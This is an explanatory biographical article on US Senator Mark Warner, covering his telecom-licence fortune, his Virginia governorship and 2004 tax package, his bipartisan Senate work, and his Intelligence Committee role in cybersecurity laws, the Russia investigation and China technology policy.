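# Mark Warner: from telecom investor to Senate Intelligence Committee leader and AI legislator

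## Education, cellular licences and the Nextel fortune, 1973–2001

Mark Warner (born 15 December 1954) is an American politician and former telecommunications investor who has represented Virginia in the US Senate, as a Democrat, since January 2009. He chaired the state Democratic Party from 1993 to 1995, lost his first Senate race in 1996 and governed Virginia from January 2002 to January 2006. He is vice chair, the most senior minority-party member, of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies and works largely in secret. He first held that post from 2017 to 2021, then chaired the committee until January 2025, when he became vice chair again. He won a fourth Senate term in November 2026. He has recently worked on bills on artificial intelligence and argued for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Profiles of Warner tend to explain his politics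 by how he made his money.

Warner applied only to colleges in Washington because he wanted to be near politics, and he entered George Washington University in 1973. Most mornings he cycled to the Capitol by seven to open mail for Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, according to the magazine profile *Is Mark Warner the Next Bill Clinton?* (Graff, 2006). He also worked for two other Connecticut Democrats, Ella Grasso and Chris Dodd. He received his BA in 1977, becoming the first in his family to finish college, and a Harvard law degree in 1980. He never practised law. The firms where he had spent his summers didn't offer him a job, and he turned down the one firm that did to take an $18,000 job as a fundraiser for the Democratic National Committee.

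Warner learned through fundraising how much a losing campaign could cost a candidate. One Connecticut candidate for Congress ended his race $300,000 in debt, with his house at risk, and Warner decided not to run for anything until he could afford to lose. He went into business instead, but his early ventures failed. One, which aimed to make oil-burning furnaces more efficient, used up his $5,000 in savings in six weeks. Another, in shopping-mall development, lasted six months. He got to know Tom McMillen, a professional basketball player in Atlanta and later a congressman, through either party work or the mall venture (accounts differ). In 1982 McMillen told him that mobile telephones might be the next big thing. Another political contact got Warner a meeting with David Chase, a Connecticut businessman. Chase agreed after about twenty minutes to put up more than $1 million, according to Mother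 Jones' *The Progressive Agenda Is Being Thwarted by Manchin, Sinema…and Mark Warner?* (2021), a critical account from the left.

### How a free licence became something to sell

A spectrum licence is permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to use certain radio frequencies in a given area. For cellular telephones, the FCC allowed two licences in each market, one for the local telephone company and one for an outsider. Anyone who wanted to compete with the telephone company needed the second licence, which the FCC gave away.

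At first the FCC chose among applicants by comparative hearing. Each applicant filed boxes of paper on coverage, expected demand and plans for expansion, and officials judged whose plan would use the frequencies best. The work became too much for the agency, according to *McCaw's mark* (Gregson, 2001), a trade-press history of McCaw Cellular, the most aggressive early buyer of licences. From 1984 the FCC awarded licences by lottery. An applicant now needed little more than a valid entry and a $200 fee, and nearly 100,000 people entered the last metropolitan round in 1986. The winners McCaw's staff tracked down included a beauty-salon owner, a group of dentists and a man living in a mobile home in the Oregon woods.

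Few of these people meant to run a telephone company. FCC rules originally required winners to build a system before selling their licences, which pushed them into partnerships with companies that could pay for towers. McCaw's lawyers successfully challenged the rule, and winners could then sell their licences without building a system. Traders priced licences per "pop", or resident of the area covered. Gregson gives a price of under $5 a pop in the early days and $250 in 1989. At those prices, a licence for a city of 200,000 people would have risen from less than $1 million to $50 million.

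Warner's job changed with the licensing rules. Poole (1996), a newspaper reporter who covered his first Senate campaign, describes him starting as a "general contractor" who supplied investors with the engineering, legal and regulatory work for an application in return for a fee and a 5 percent share. Lotteries made polished applications less valuable and led applicants in most big cities to form "settlement groups", whose members agreed beforehand to divide the licence if any one of them won. Dozens of people then owned small shares of a single market, while operators wanted whole markets. Warner became the middleman who combined the shares, and he took a commission on each trade.

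After a lottery in February 1986, Warner persuaded a group of winners to let him sell their rights as a package. He sold six markets for more than $20 million, and Mother Jones puts his cut at nearly $2 million in 2021 money. Consumer prices in 2021 were about two and a half times those in 1986, so he probably received around $800,000, or some 4 percent of the sale price. He had learned the method on a smaller sale, when the price of a client's rights rose from $200,000 to $1 million. His later partner James Murray wrote that Warner's share of that sale was "the better part of a year's pay for a few hours work".

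### Columbia Capital and the founding of Nextel

Warner co-founded Capital Cellular, which set up a kind of stock market in small slices of licences. He then joined Murray in Columbia Cellular, which brokered $4 billion of deals between lottery winners and telephone companies. That business led to Columbia Capital, founded in 1989 in Alexandria, Virginia, which grew into a venture capital firm, investing in young companies in return for part ownership. *JOHN WARNER'S LATEST AD TAKES CAMPAIGN ON A NEGATIVE TURN* (Poole, 1996) reported that most of his wealth came from brokering while the industry consolidated in the late 1980s, and from raising money for wireless companies that later went public. The lotteries themselves contributed less than his critics implied. By the end of 1995, his largest holdings were in Nextel, Saville and Telular.

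Nextel began as Fleet Call, which Morgan O'Brien, a former FCC lawyer, founded in April 1987 to buy small dispatch-radio businesses, whose services let taxi firms and plumbers talk to their drivers. The frequencies resembled cellular ones and cost much less, according to RCR Wireless' *Beyond any expectations…*, a trade-press history. Within fifteen months Fleet Call was the largest privately held operator in its field. In April 1990 it announced a $500 million plan for digital networks in six cities. The FCC approved the plan in February 1991, letting a dispatch company compete for telephone customers in markets where the agency had licensed only two cellular carriers. Fleet Call went public in early 1992 and renamed itself Nextel in 1993.

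Sources differ on whether Warner was a founder of Nextel or an early investor in it. Roll Call's *That Ringing in His Ears?* calls him an early investor, but it also quotes him joking, when a phone rang during one of his speeches, that "as founder of Nextel" he heard "cha-ching, cha-ching" where other people heard a nuisance. George Washington University's alumni biography, *Mark R. Warner*, says he co-founded "the company that became Nextel", and Virginia Business' *2026 Virginia Power 50 List* (2026) describes him as a co-founder.

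Accounts centred on the company do not name Warner as a founder. Rutgers WINLAB's *NEXTEL HISTORY*, a copy of a company history, credits O'Brien and Brian McAuley. Jack Markell, an early Nextel executive and later governor of Delaware, calls the same two men "our founders" in *Nextel is running out of minutes* (2012) and thanks Warner separately for "insight and support". The Wireless History Foundation's biography of O'Brien lists four founders, not including Warner, but its biography of Warner says that he co-founded Fleet Call after several years running Columbia Capital. That order is impossible, since Fleet Call is two years older than Columbia Capital.

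Reporting from 1996, when Warner was running for the Senate and had good reason to promote his business record, describes a smaller role. RCR Wireless' *TELECOM BROKERING VETERAN WARNER RUNS FOR VA. SENATE SEAT* credits him with "having a hand in the build-up" of McCaw and Nextel. The candidate biography printed with Poole's profile lists him as the founder of MRW Enterprises and Columbia Capital, but not of Nextel.

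Graff's account falls between the two versions. He writes that Warner "helped" O'Brien found Fleet Call in 1987 and quotes O'Brien: "He was very useful in those days as we blundered our way around." Wired's *Mark Warner Takes on Big Tech and Russian Spies* (2020) uses nearly the same wording as Graff, so it adds little independent support. O'Brien's remark is probably the best evidence available, because he is the undisputed founder and places Warner there at the start, but it describes Warner as a helper. "Early investor and adviser" fits everything above except Warner's joke and the biographies that flatter him, while "co-founder" is accurate only in a loose sense. Fleet Call's incorporation papers or share prospectus could still change that conclusion.

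### What he is worth, and the 2016 auction

Published figures for Warner's wealth vary by a factor of more than three, mostly because financial disclosure forms don't give exact amounts. Members of Congress report each asset and debt within a range, such as $15,001 to $50,000, and the top range is $50 million or more (Spotlight PA, 2026). Warner's disclosure for the end of 1995 put his wealth between $58 million and $204 million, so a reporter could fairly print either "at least $58 million" or the midpoint of $131 million. News reports that year put it at more than $100 million, while his opponent's advertising put it at $150 million.

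Later estimates of Warner's wealth also differ by method. Roll Call's 2010 figure of "at least $70 million" is a minimum. Its *The 50 Richest List* (2013) describes the method, which adds the bottom of every asset range and subtracts the bottom of every debt range, and says the true figure is probably "much higher" for many members. NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, instead uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible totals. Washingtonian gave more than $257 million for 2012, using figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, a group that tracks money in politics. The gap between the 2010 and 2012 figures does not show that Warner's fortune nearly quadrupled in two years.

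Wired estimated Warner's net worth at about $90 million in 2020. Among recent estimates, Quiver Quantitative's *Net Worth Update* (2026), which tracks the market price of his traded holdings, gives $201.5 million, and the most widely cited figures are $214 million and $215 million. Before the 2001 governor's race, he listed his own wealth at close to $200 million. The figures show that he has been very rich throughout his time in office, but they don't support a much more precise conclusion.

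The kind of assets Warner owns has caused more trouble than the size of his fortune. During the 1996 campaign, he said that a seat on the Senate's communications panel would force him to put his telecom holdings into a blind trust, an arrangement in which the owner does not know what the trustee holds. "I don't want to even have the hint of conflict of interest," he told RCR Wireless. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Crafting a Successful Incentive Auction* (2014) shows that he was a member of the committee in December 2013, when it held a hearing on a coming FCC auction of television frequencies to wireless companies.

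In February 2016 the Washington Post reported that Columbia Capital intended to bid in the government's auction of airwaves. Fung, in *A surprise player emerges in the government’s historic auction of airwaves*, noted that Warner's 2014 disclosures still showed substantial investments in the firm. Warner's spokeswoman replied that he had held "no role at Columbia Capital" since before he became governor in 2002, and that a trustee had managed his investments over the same period. According to Fierce Network, the firm had also just hired a former deputy chief of the FCC's wireless bureau.

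Channel 51, a bidder backed by Columbia Capital, won eight licences for more than $1 billion. Credits for "small" bidders cut its bill to $859 million (Meyer, 2017, *T-Mobile US, Dish, Comcast dominate 600 MHz incentive auction, Verizon a no-show*).

The spokeswoman's answer addresses control of the money. A trustee who makes the decisions keeps Warner from directing it, but he could still gain if the firm did well, and he would know about the holding because it is listed on his own public disclosure form. Her statement also said "trustee", which is a weaker assurance than the blind trust he had described in 1996. His conflict was one of financial interest, and none of this is evidence that he used his office to help the firm. Fierce Network's account of the bid describes no such act. Columbia Capital has stayed in the business, and FCC's *Reminder of Construction Obligations for Wireless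 Licensees* (2025) is a letter telling the firm to meet its deadlines for putting another set of frequencies to use.

### Party work and the 1996 race

By 1989 Warner was wealthy enough to work in politics without a salary. He coordinated Douglas Wilder's campaign for governor of Virginia without pay and contributed $60,000 of his own money. Wilder won by the narrowest margin in the state's history and became the first African American elected governor of any state. Warner ran the transition, sat on the state transportation board from 1990 to 1994 and chaired the state Democratic Party from 1993 to 1995.

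He then ran against John Warner, a popular three-term Republican senator and no relation, and spent nearly $10 million of his own money on the campaign. He made technology his theme, telling RCR Wireless that the country was at the start of a "technology revolution that's going to outstrip what the industrial revolution did" and that Congress was not asking the right questions about it. He was talking about computers and networks, decades before he wrote any AI bill, which is some evidence that his interest in governing new technology predates the AI boom.

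In October, a television advertisement from John Warner's campaign accused Mark Warner of building his fortune on political connections and government loopholes. A week later, the campaign compared him to the "robber barons" of the nineteenth century (Poole, 1996, *JOHN WARNER SAYS HIS RIVAL IS HIMSELF A SPECIAL INTEREST*, reporting both attacks). Part of the charge was true by Mark Warner's own account. Party contacts had led him to McMillen and to Chase, and in 1990 he had told an interviewer that the government had "basically given away tens of billions of dollars" in public assets. He argued that anyone with $200 could have applied, and that the Senate should have blocked the lottery if it was such an obvious boondoggle.

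Murray, Warner's partner, offered Poole a different excuse, that the lottery looked like a huge giveaway only in hindsight and "no one knew it then". But Mark Fowler, the FCC chairman who ran the lotteries, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1985 that they were "one of the biggest welfare programs in the United States", according to Orlando Weekly. He testified eleven months before the draw from which Warner sold his six markets. Fowler's testimony undermines Murray's excuse but somewhat supports Warner's, since senators heard the warning and did not act on it. Congress did not let the FCC auction spectrum until 1993.

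Mother Jones infers from this episode that Warner later resisted higher capital gains taxes and a major labour bill because he mistook a government windfall for the reward of enterprise. Warner said in his 2008 convention speech that he got in on the ground floor "with luck and a lot of hard work".

Mark Warner trailed John Warner by 20 points in the October polls but lost the election by 52 percent to 47. He went back to Columbia Capital as the internet boom began. He used some of his money to start four venture capital funds in parts of Virginia that had lost their tobacco and textile jobs, and he courted rural voters in those areas when he ran for governor in 2001.

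## Governor of Virginia and the first Senate years, 2002–2016

Warner won the governorship in November 2001 with 52 percent of the vote, 96,943 votes ahead of Mark Earley, a Republican former state attorney general. Kromkowski's *The Virginia Elections and State Elected Officials Database Project* lists spending of $20.3 million for Warner and $10.5 million for Earley. Much of that gap probably opened late. The week before the vote, the conservative journalist Fred Barnes reported in his Washington Examiner column *Earley to Bed?* that Warner had raised only about 30 percent more than Earley, including $800,000 of his own money. Barnes thought Warner's move to the centre mattered more than the money. Since his 1996 Senate race, Warner had changed his positions on guns, taxes, parole and welfare.

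He also made some 40 visits to southwest Virginia, sponsored a NASCAR racing truck and commissioned a bluegrass campaign song. A well-known hunting advocate, Sherry Crumley, joined his campaign after taking him turkey shooting. The National Rifle Association, which would normally have backed the Republican, endorsed nobody. An Earley campaign worker said in *Chasing Bubba*, a Style Weekly profile, that this kept the association's local network out of the race. Warner took 51.4 percent in southwest Virginia. The regional venture capital funds he had started there were not a great financial success, but he could point to them when he campaigned.

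Warner said he would not raise taxes, but he supported letting northern Virginians vote on a higher regional sales tax for roads. Earley told him in a debate that nobody looks for a referendum to raise taxes "unless you want to raise taxes".

### The budget he inherited

Warner and his predecessor, the Republican Jim Gilmore, later described the same budget in ways that are hard to reconcile. Brown (2001), one of Gilmore's officials, told legislators in *Governor Gilmore's proposed budget for 2002 and the 2002-2004 biennium* that authorised spending for the year to June 2002 exceeded expected resources by $929 million. With Gilmore's proposed additions, the gap was $1.2 billion. Warner used the $1.2 billion figure in his first address to the legislature, *The State of the Commonwealth Address 2002*. He added $2 billion for the following two years and $1 billion for the two after that, for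 a total of $4.2 billion, which he called "approaching $5 billion".

The state's rainy day fund held $726 million in September 2001. Brown projected that it would hold $934 million by the following spring, after a scheduled deposit, and Gilmore planned to withdraw half of that. When Gilmore ran against Warner for the Senate in 2008, his spokeswoman wrote that Warner had inherited a balanced budget and "a fully funded $1 billion Rainy Day Fund" (Gamonal, 2008, *No shortfall on Gilmore's watch*). The budget was balanced only in that Gilmore had proposed ways to close the gap, as the state constitution required. The $1 billion figure was Brown's projection rounded up, and it left out Gilmore's planned withdrawal.

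Warner's figure for the budget shortfall also grew over time. State revenue fell 3.8 percent in the year to June 2002, the weakest result in records going back four decades. Warner's finance secretary, Bennett (2002), then announced a further $1.5 billion shortfall in *Actual General Fund Revenues for FY2002*. By January 2004 Warner was saying he had closed a gap of more than $6 billion. *What's a "Budget Shortfall"?*, a Bacon's Rebellion commentary by an opponent of higher taxes, contains a breakdown of the gap from Warner's finance office. About $3 billion was lost revenue over three years, and $3.1 billion was spending on schools, prisons, Medicaid and other programmes that the law required but the budget had not covered. The state made $3.3 billion of cuts, but required spending rose, so total general fund spending fell by only about $200 million.

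Warner inherited a serious shortfall of between $3 billion and $4 billion, according to estimates from early 2002. The rest of the $6 billion shortfall accumulated during his first two years, mostly because the recession lasted longer than either administration expected.

### The referendums and the 2004 tax package

Warner first tried to raise new money through regional referendums. In November 2002, northern Virginia and Hampton Roads, the coastal region around Norfolk, voted on higher regional sales taxes for transport. Warner campaigned for both measures, and in *Restoring Fiscal Integrity to Virginia Government is Highest Priority* (2002) he described the two regions' roads as "chronically choked". Both measures failed, but on the same day voters across the state approved bonds for colleges and parks, which he had also campaigned for, according to Connection Newspapers' *Warner Throws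 Down the Gauntlet on Tax Referendum*.

He took his next proposal to the legislature, where Republicans controlled both houses. His late 2003 plan would have added one cent on the dollar to the sales tax, raised income tax for wealthier households, and raised the cigarette tax, which at 2.5 cents a pack was the lowest in the country. The plan was worth about $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Va.'s Warner a possible 2008 contender*. William Howell, the Republican Speaker of the House of Delegates, released a report estimating that the sales tax increase would cost $10 billion and eliminate 28,000 jobs.

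John Chichester, the Republican chairman of the state Senate's finance committee, wanted to go much further than Warner. He proposed a $2.5 billion package, and the Senate passed one of nearly $4 billion, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Virginia tax hike could lead to higher taxes elsewhere* (2004) reported. This made Warner's plan the moderate option for the House, which had been choosing between his taxes and none.

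The compromise that passed in April 2004 raised the sales tax from 4.5 to 5 percent and the cigarette tax to 20 cents a pack, then to 30. It cut the tax on food and some income taxes, and capped the state's payments to local governments for reducing the unpopular car tax. Fifteen Republican senators and 19 Republican delegates voted for it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Savior or GOP traitor Virginia lawmaker dubbed both* (2005). The package raised $1.5 billion over the two years 2004–06, or about $750 million a year, according to a Commonwealth of Virginia budget report. Other accounts often give $1.5 billion as the annual figure.

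Warner argued mainly that the tax plan would protect Virginia's AAA credit rating, the highest available, which keeps down the state's borrowing costs. In January 2004 he warned that Virginia would lose the rating unless it acted at once, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tax restructuring plan tops Virginia governor's agenda* (2004) reported. He gave this warning before the vote, although some opponents later suspected him of rewriting history on this point. The Washington Times reported in November 2003 that the rating agency Moody's had warned Virginia to rebuild its reserve, which had fallen to $247 million that June. Moody's credited the tax plan when it confirmed the rating in May 2004.

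Besides the rating, Warner cited spending needs, telling legislators that the state faced at least $700 million in additional education costs, plus $800 million for Medicaid. The new budget gave schools $758 million more over two years, about half of it from a quarter-cent of the sales tax, according to Education Week (2004). A package designed only to satisfy Moody's could have been smaller.

His critics made two charges. One was that he broke his campaign promise not to raise taxes, and he did propose raising them two years after taking office. Reason Foundation's *Virginia Passes $1.6 Billion Tax Hike*, a libertarian commentary, called the package an example of broken tax promises but noted that the legislature had approved nearly 38 percent more than he originally sought.

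The other charge was that the state never needed the money. The revenue figures support this more than Warner allowed. Revenue in the year to June 2004 grew 9.7 percent and beat the forecast by $324 million, before the main increases took effect that September. Haner, in *Reality Check*, showed that the surplus could be $677 million if unspent balances were included, or zero after the state had committed the money to other uses. The next budget proposal, described in the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Resources*, had $1.2 billion more for 2004–06 than legislators had planned on, including lottery income. Revenue in the year to June 2005 was $545 million above a forecast that already counted the new taxes. Those last two gains came to about $1.75 billion, slightly more than the tax package was supposed to raise over the same two years.

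Nobody could have counted on the 2005 surplus in the winter of 2003–04. More than three-quarters of it came from volatile taxes on investment and other non-wage income, corporate profits and property deals. *Actual General Fund Revenues for Fiscal Year 2005* (Bennett, 2005) showed that Maryland, North Carolina and other states had the same surprise. Revenue from a boom in share and house prices is poorly suited to funding teachers' salaries, which continue after the boom ends. The state constitution also required Virginia to put $402 million of the surplus into its reserve.

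The critics' best evidence comes from the months just before the vote. The Washington Examiner's *Dim Bulb* (2008) said that Bennett had told Warner between February and May 2004 that revenue was rising by 9.7 percent "per month". The figure must mean growth over the previous year, since 9.7 percent was the result for the whole year. Even so, the account suggests that Warner knew the recovery was strong while he was still pressing for the tax increase. Only a few days after the legislature voted, the finance department indicated that there would be a surplus, according to The Washington Times (2004). The increase was a reasonable precaution when Warner proposed it but was harder to justify by the time it passed.

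### Technology in state government

Warner described governing in business terms. In his first address, he asked for a six-year financial plan because, he said, "no business would prosper for long" with a two-year one. Warner, a former telecom investor, also asked for empty conduits for fibre-optic cable under every new road, so that rural areas could get fast connections later. From 2004 a cooperative funded by the federal government and Virginia's tobacco-settlement commission laid several hundred miles of fibre across the south of the state.

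Warner's largest technology project was consolidating the state's computing. In 2003 the legislature created the Virginia Information Technologies Agency to take over the computers, networks and technical staff of about 90 state agencies. In November 2005, two months before Warner left office, the state signed a ten-year contract worth about $2.3 billion with Northrop Grumman, a defence company. The firm would pay to replace old equipment and recover the cost through fees. It also agreed to put a backup data centre in Lebanon, a small town in the southwest, which supported Warner's rural jobs policy.

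The results were poor for years. In 2009 the legislature's audit commission reported missed deadlines and dissatisfied agencies. In August 2010 a storage failure disabled systems at 26 agencies, and motor vehicle offices could not issue driving licences for about a week. The state and the company eventually sued each other, and Virginia left the contract early, in 2018. Later governors were in office for most of that period, but a single failure did so much damage because Warner's administration had chosen to give one supplier nearly all of the state's computing.

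None of this hurt him at the time. Style Weekly put his approval at 76 percent in September 2005, without naming a poll, and other published figures from his last months in office range from 71 to 80 percent. Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms, so he could not seek re-election in 2005. He considered running for president, decided against it in October 2006, and ran for the Senate in 2008 against Gilmore, who attacked him over the tax increase. Warner won with 65 percent and lost only six of the state's counties and independent cities. The landslide is weaker evidence of how voters viewed the tax increase than it seems, because Warner had other advantages. He had outraised Gilmore by more than nine to one, and a Virginia Commonwealth University poll found that only 23 percent of adults viewed Gilmore favourably, against 47 percent for Warner.

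### One Republican partner at a time

In the Senate, Warner tried to repeat the approach that had worked with Chichester. He would find a Republican who cared about the same problem, draft a proposal with him and then look for votes.

His clearest success was his work on Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Chris Dodd, for whom Warner had worked as a student, now chaired the Senate Banking Committee. He paired Warner with Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican and former construction businessman, to work out what the government should do when a giant bank fails. Part of their answer was the "living will", a plan each large bank must file showing how it could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, jointly find the plan not credible, they can require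 the bank to hold more capital, and eventually to sell parts of itself. In April 2016, six years after the law passed, the two regulators found that five of the eight largest US banks still had no credible plan.

Corker voted against the final bill. Democrats passed it with three other Republicans, so his help with the drafting was enough.

The Gang of Six began with Warner and Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and grew to three senators from each party. In July 2011, the year Warner joined the Intelligence Committee, they published an outline to reduce deficits by about $3.7 trillion over ten years through spending cuts, changes to benefit programmes and higher tax revenue. President Obama praised it, but House Republican leaders rejected the higher revenue, and the outline never became a bill. It may also have hurt Obama's private negotiations with the Republican Speaker, John Boehner,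 because Obama asked Boehner for more revenue after the senators endorsed a higher figure. Those talks collapsed within days, though each side blamed the other.

Leadership support explains the difference better than subject matter does. Bank failure is technical and taxes divide the parties, but the bill Warner and Corker wrote in 2013 to replace Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled mortgage companies, was also technical. A version of it cleared the Banking Committee in 2014 but never reached a vote of the full Senate. Party leaders had already decided to pass Dodd-Frank, and the other two efforts lacked that commitment. Chichester was able to give Warner similar support in 2004 because he ran the committee that wrote the Virginia Senate's budget. A willing Republican could improve a bill that was already moving, but could not make the leadership take one up.

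Warner, who had a reputation for working across party lines, nearly lost his seat in 2014. He had led comfortably in the polls but beat Ed Gillespie, a former Republican Party chairman, by only 17,727 votes, less than one percentage point. Votes from the northern Virginia suburbs gave him the win, but he lost badly in the southern and southwestern counties he had courted since the 1990s. WTVR's *What happened to Mark Warner* (2014) described those losses as a blow to his identity as a "radical centrist".

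## Intelligence Committee leadership and cybersecurity, 2011–2026

The Senate Intelligence Committee suited Warner's habit of working with one Republican partner at a time. He joined it in 2011 and became vice chair in January 2017, when Dianne Feinstein of California left the post to lead the Democrats on the Judiciary Committee. He became chair on 3 February 2021, shortly after Democrats took control of the Senate. He held that position until 3 January 2025 and has been vice chair again since.

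### What the committee and its chair can do

The Senate created the committee in 1976, after an inquiry led by Senator Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. Members receive classified briefings that most senators do not. They write the annual intelligence authorization bill, which sets the agencies' spending in a classified annex and often changes intelligence law. They question nominees for posts such as director of national intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies. They also run investigations, which the committee's rules require at least five members to request.

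The chair calls meetings and decides which bills and nominees the committee considers, and when. The vice chair presides only if the chair is absent. The gap in power between them is narrower than on other committees, because the majority party normally has just one more seat than the minority, whatever the balance of the full Senate. Both leaders belong to the "Gang of Eight", the members of Congress whom the president must inform about even the most sensitive covert operations. The chair can't force testimony alone, because the Intelligence Committee's rules leave the decision to issue a subpoena to the committee. Most Senate committees similarly need either the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client guide from the law firm Jenner & Block.

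Two events in 2025 showed the limits of Warner's power as vice chair. He opposed Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, but the committee approved her 9 to 8 along party lines. Oversight visits also depend heavily on agencies letting senators in, and that September the Pentagon cancelled Warner's classified visit to a spy agency in Virginia after the far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked him online.

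### The Cybersecurity Caucus and two laws

In June 2016 Warner and Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, founded the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus. The caucus was an informal group with no power to issue subpoenas or approve bills, and it existed mainly to teach senators and their staff about cybersecurity.

In October 2016 attackers took over tens of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, largely by trying factory-set passwords that the owners had never changed. They used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, which cut off Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of a day. The owners barely noticed, and neither they nor the manufacturers bore the cost of the attack, so they didn't have much reason to pay for better security. Warner called this an "obvious market failure".

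He and Gardner introduced a bill in August 2017 that used the government's buying power instead of regulating every manufacturer. Companies selling connected devices to federal agencies would have had to promise that the devices could receive security updates, had no fixed passwords and contained no known flaws. The bill did not pass. A 2019 version instead required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, to write the detailed requirements, which it could update without a new law. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, sponsored the House bill that Congress eventually passed. In November 2020, two weeks after Gardner lost his seat, the Senate approved it by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects.

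Trump signed the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act on 4 December 2020. Two years later, it began barring agencies from buying or using devices that would keep them from meeting NIST's standards. Agency heads can waive the ban for national security, for research, or if they have secured the device another way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in December 2022 that the White House budget office had not yet set up the required waiver process. The law doesn't cover what households buy, so it helps them only if manufacturers choose to sell the safer devices to everyone.

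Warner contributed a great deal to this law. He and Gardner had the idea and wrote the first draft, and the enacted version kept the 2017 approach of working through federal purchasing.

The SolarWinds attack led to the second law. During 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies and around 100 companies. The government learned of the attack because FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, chose to report the breach, though no general federal law required it to. Warner held a public hearing on the attack in February 2021, three weeks after he became chair, and asked what would have happened if FireEye had kept quiet.

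In July 2021 Warner introduced a bill with two Republicans on the committee, Marco Rubio of Florida and Susan Collins of Maine. It would have required federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, to report a breach to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 24 hours. A company that failed to report could have been fined up to 0.5 percent of its annual revenue for each day of delay. Business groups objected that companies know very little in the first day and would submit poor reports. Gary Peters and Rob Portman, who led the Senate's homeland security committee, wrote a rival bill that allowed 72 hours and relied on subpoenas instead of fines.

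Congress mostly adopted the Peters–Portman version in March 2022. The law requires infrastructure operators to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Warner had brought mandatory reporting into active debate and helped negotiate the compromise, but he lost on the deadline and the fines, the two provisions that distinguished his bill. The duty to report depended on CISA writing a detailed rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, estimating that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

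### The Russia investigation

Less than two weeks after Warner became vice chair, he and the chairman, Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, announced an investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It lasted more than three and a half years. A small bipartisan staff interviewed more than 200 witnesses and reviewed over a million pages of documents, mostly in private. Burr and Warner tried to agree on facts before publishing anything. The House Intelligence Committee's inquiry, by contrast, ended in 2018 with a Republican report that its Democrats rejected.

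The results came out in five volumes between July 2019 and August 2020:

| Volume | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Election systems | Russia probably scanned systems in all 50 states; the committee found no evidence of changed votes |
| 2 | Social media | The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, worked to help Trump and targeted Black Americans more than any other group |
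| 3 | The Obama administration's response | Officials acted late and cautiously, partly from fear of seeming to take sides |
| 4 | The spy agencies' January 2017 assessment | The conclusion that Russia had tried to help Trump was sound, and analysts faced no political pressure to reach it |
| 5 | Contacts with the Trump campaign | Campaign chairman Paul Manafort's dealings with a Russian intelligence officer were a "grave counterintelligence threat" |

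The fifth volume, nearly 1,000 pages long, called Manafort's associate Konstantin Kilimnik a Russian intelligence officer. Special counsel Robert Mueller's report had said only that the FBI assessed Kilimnik to have ties to Russian intelligence. The committee found that Manafort had passed him internal campaign polling but could not reliably establish why. It also criticised the FBI for giving too much credence to the Steele dossier, a collection of unproven allegations about Trump.

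Members approved the fifth volume by 14 votes to 1, then published conflicting interpretations of it. Six Republicans, including Rubio, wrote that the committee had found no evidence that Trump or his campaign colluded with the Russian government. Five Democrats wrote that the volume showed members of the campaign cooperating with Russia's effort. Warner did not sign the Democrats' statement, though he described "a breathtaking level of contacts" between Trump officials and Russian operatives. The two parties could endorse the same facts largely because the main text contained no judgment on whether they amounted to collusion. This omission limited the report, but without it the committee would probably have split along party lines, as the House inquiry did.

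Warner's fellow Democrat Ron Wyden of Oregon had also objected earlier, dissenting from the first volume because he thought it left too much of election security to the states. He argued that nobody had examined enough voting machines to be sure that no votes had changed.

Warner still considered Russia the main offender in July 2026, when Trump used a televised address to accuse China of interfering in American elections from 2020 onwards. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Sen. Warner says he won't vote to confirm Jay Clayton as DNI* (2026), he said Russia had been "far and away the most prominent player, usually on behalf of Trump." He thought Iran usually worked against Trump, while China cared less about candidates than about making Americans lose confidence. Senators from both parties on the committee said the documents Trump had declassified contained mostly known information and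 no proof of a stolen election.

### Huawei and the RESTRICT Act

Warner has treated China mainly as a competitor in technology. From 2018 he and Republican colleagues arranged classified briefings for company executives and university leaders on the risks of doing business in China. His leading example was Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. He argued that Chinese law could compel the company to help the country's spies, and that a supplier that updates a network's software has the means to help them. Huawei said it would never comply. Public evidence showed that some of its products had poor security, but there was much less evidence of deliberate back doors.

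Western carriers had few other suppliers, and none was American. Warner, who had made his money in wireless, wanted the government to pay for an alternative. In January 2020 he and Burr proposed spending more than $1 billion on open radio networks, which let a carrier combine equipment from different makers instead of buying a whole system from one. Congress put $1.5 billion into a fund for this in 2022.

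Warner also thought Washington was wasting time by dealing with foreign technology companies one at a time: first Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, then Huawei, then the video app TikTok. The RESTRICT Act, which he introduced in March 2023 with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, would have created a single process for the Commerce Department to review technology linked to six "foreign adversaries" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela's government under Nicolás Maduro). If the department found an undue risk, it could have required changes or blocked the product. The bill would also have created a power separate from the emergency-powers law that Trump used in his first attempt to ban TikTok. Courts stopped that attempt in 2020, partly because the law protects the exchange of information materials such as films and publications, an exception the RESTRICT Act did not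 include.

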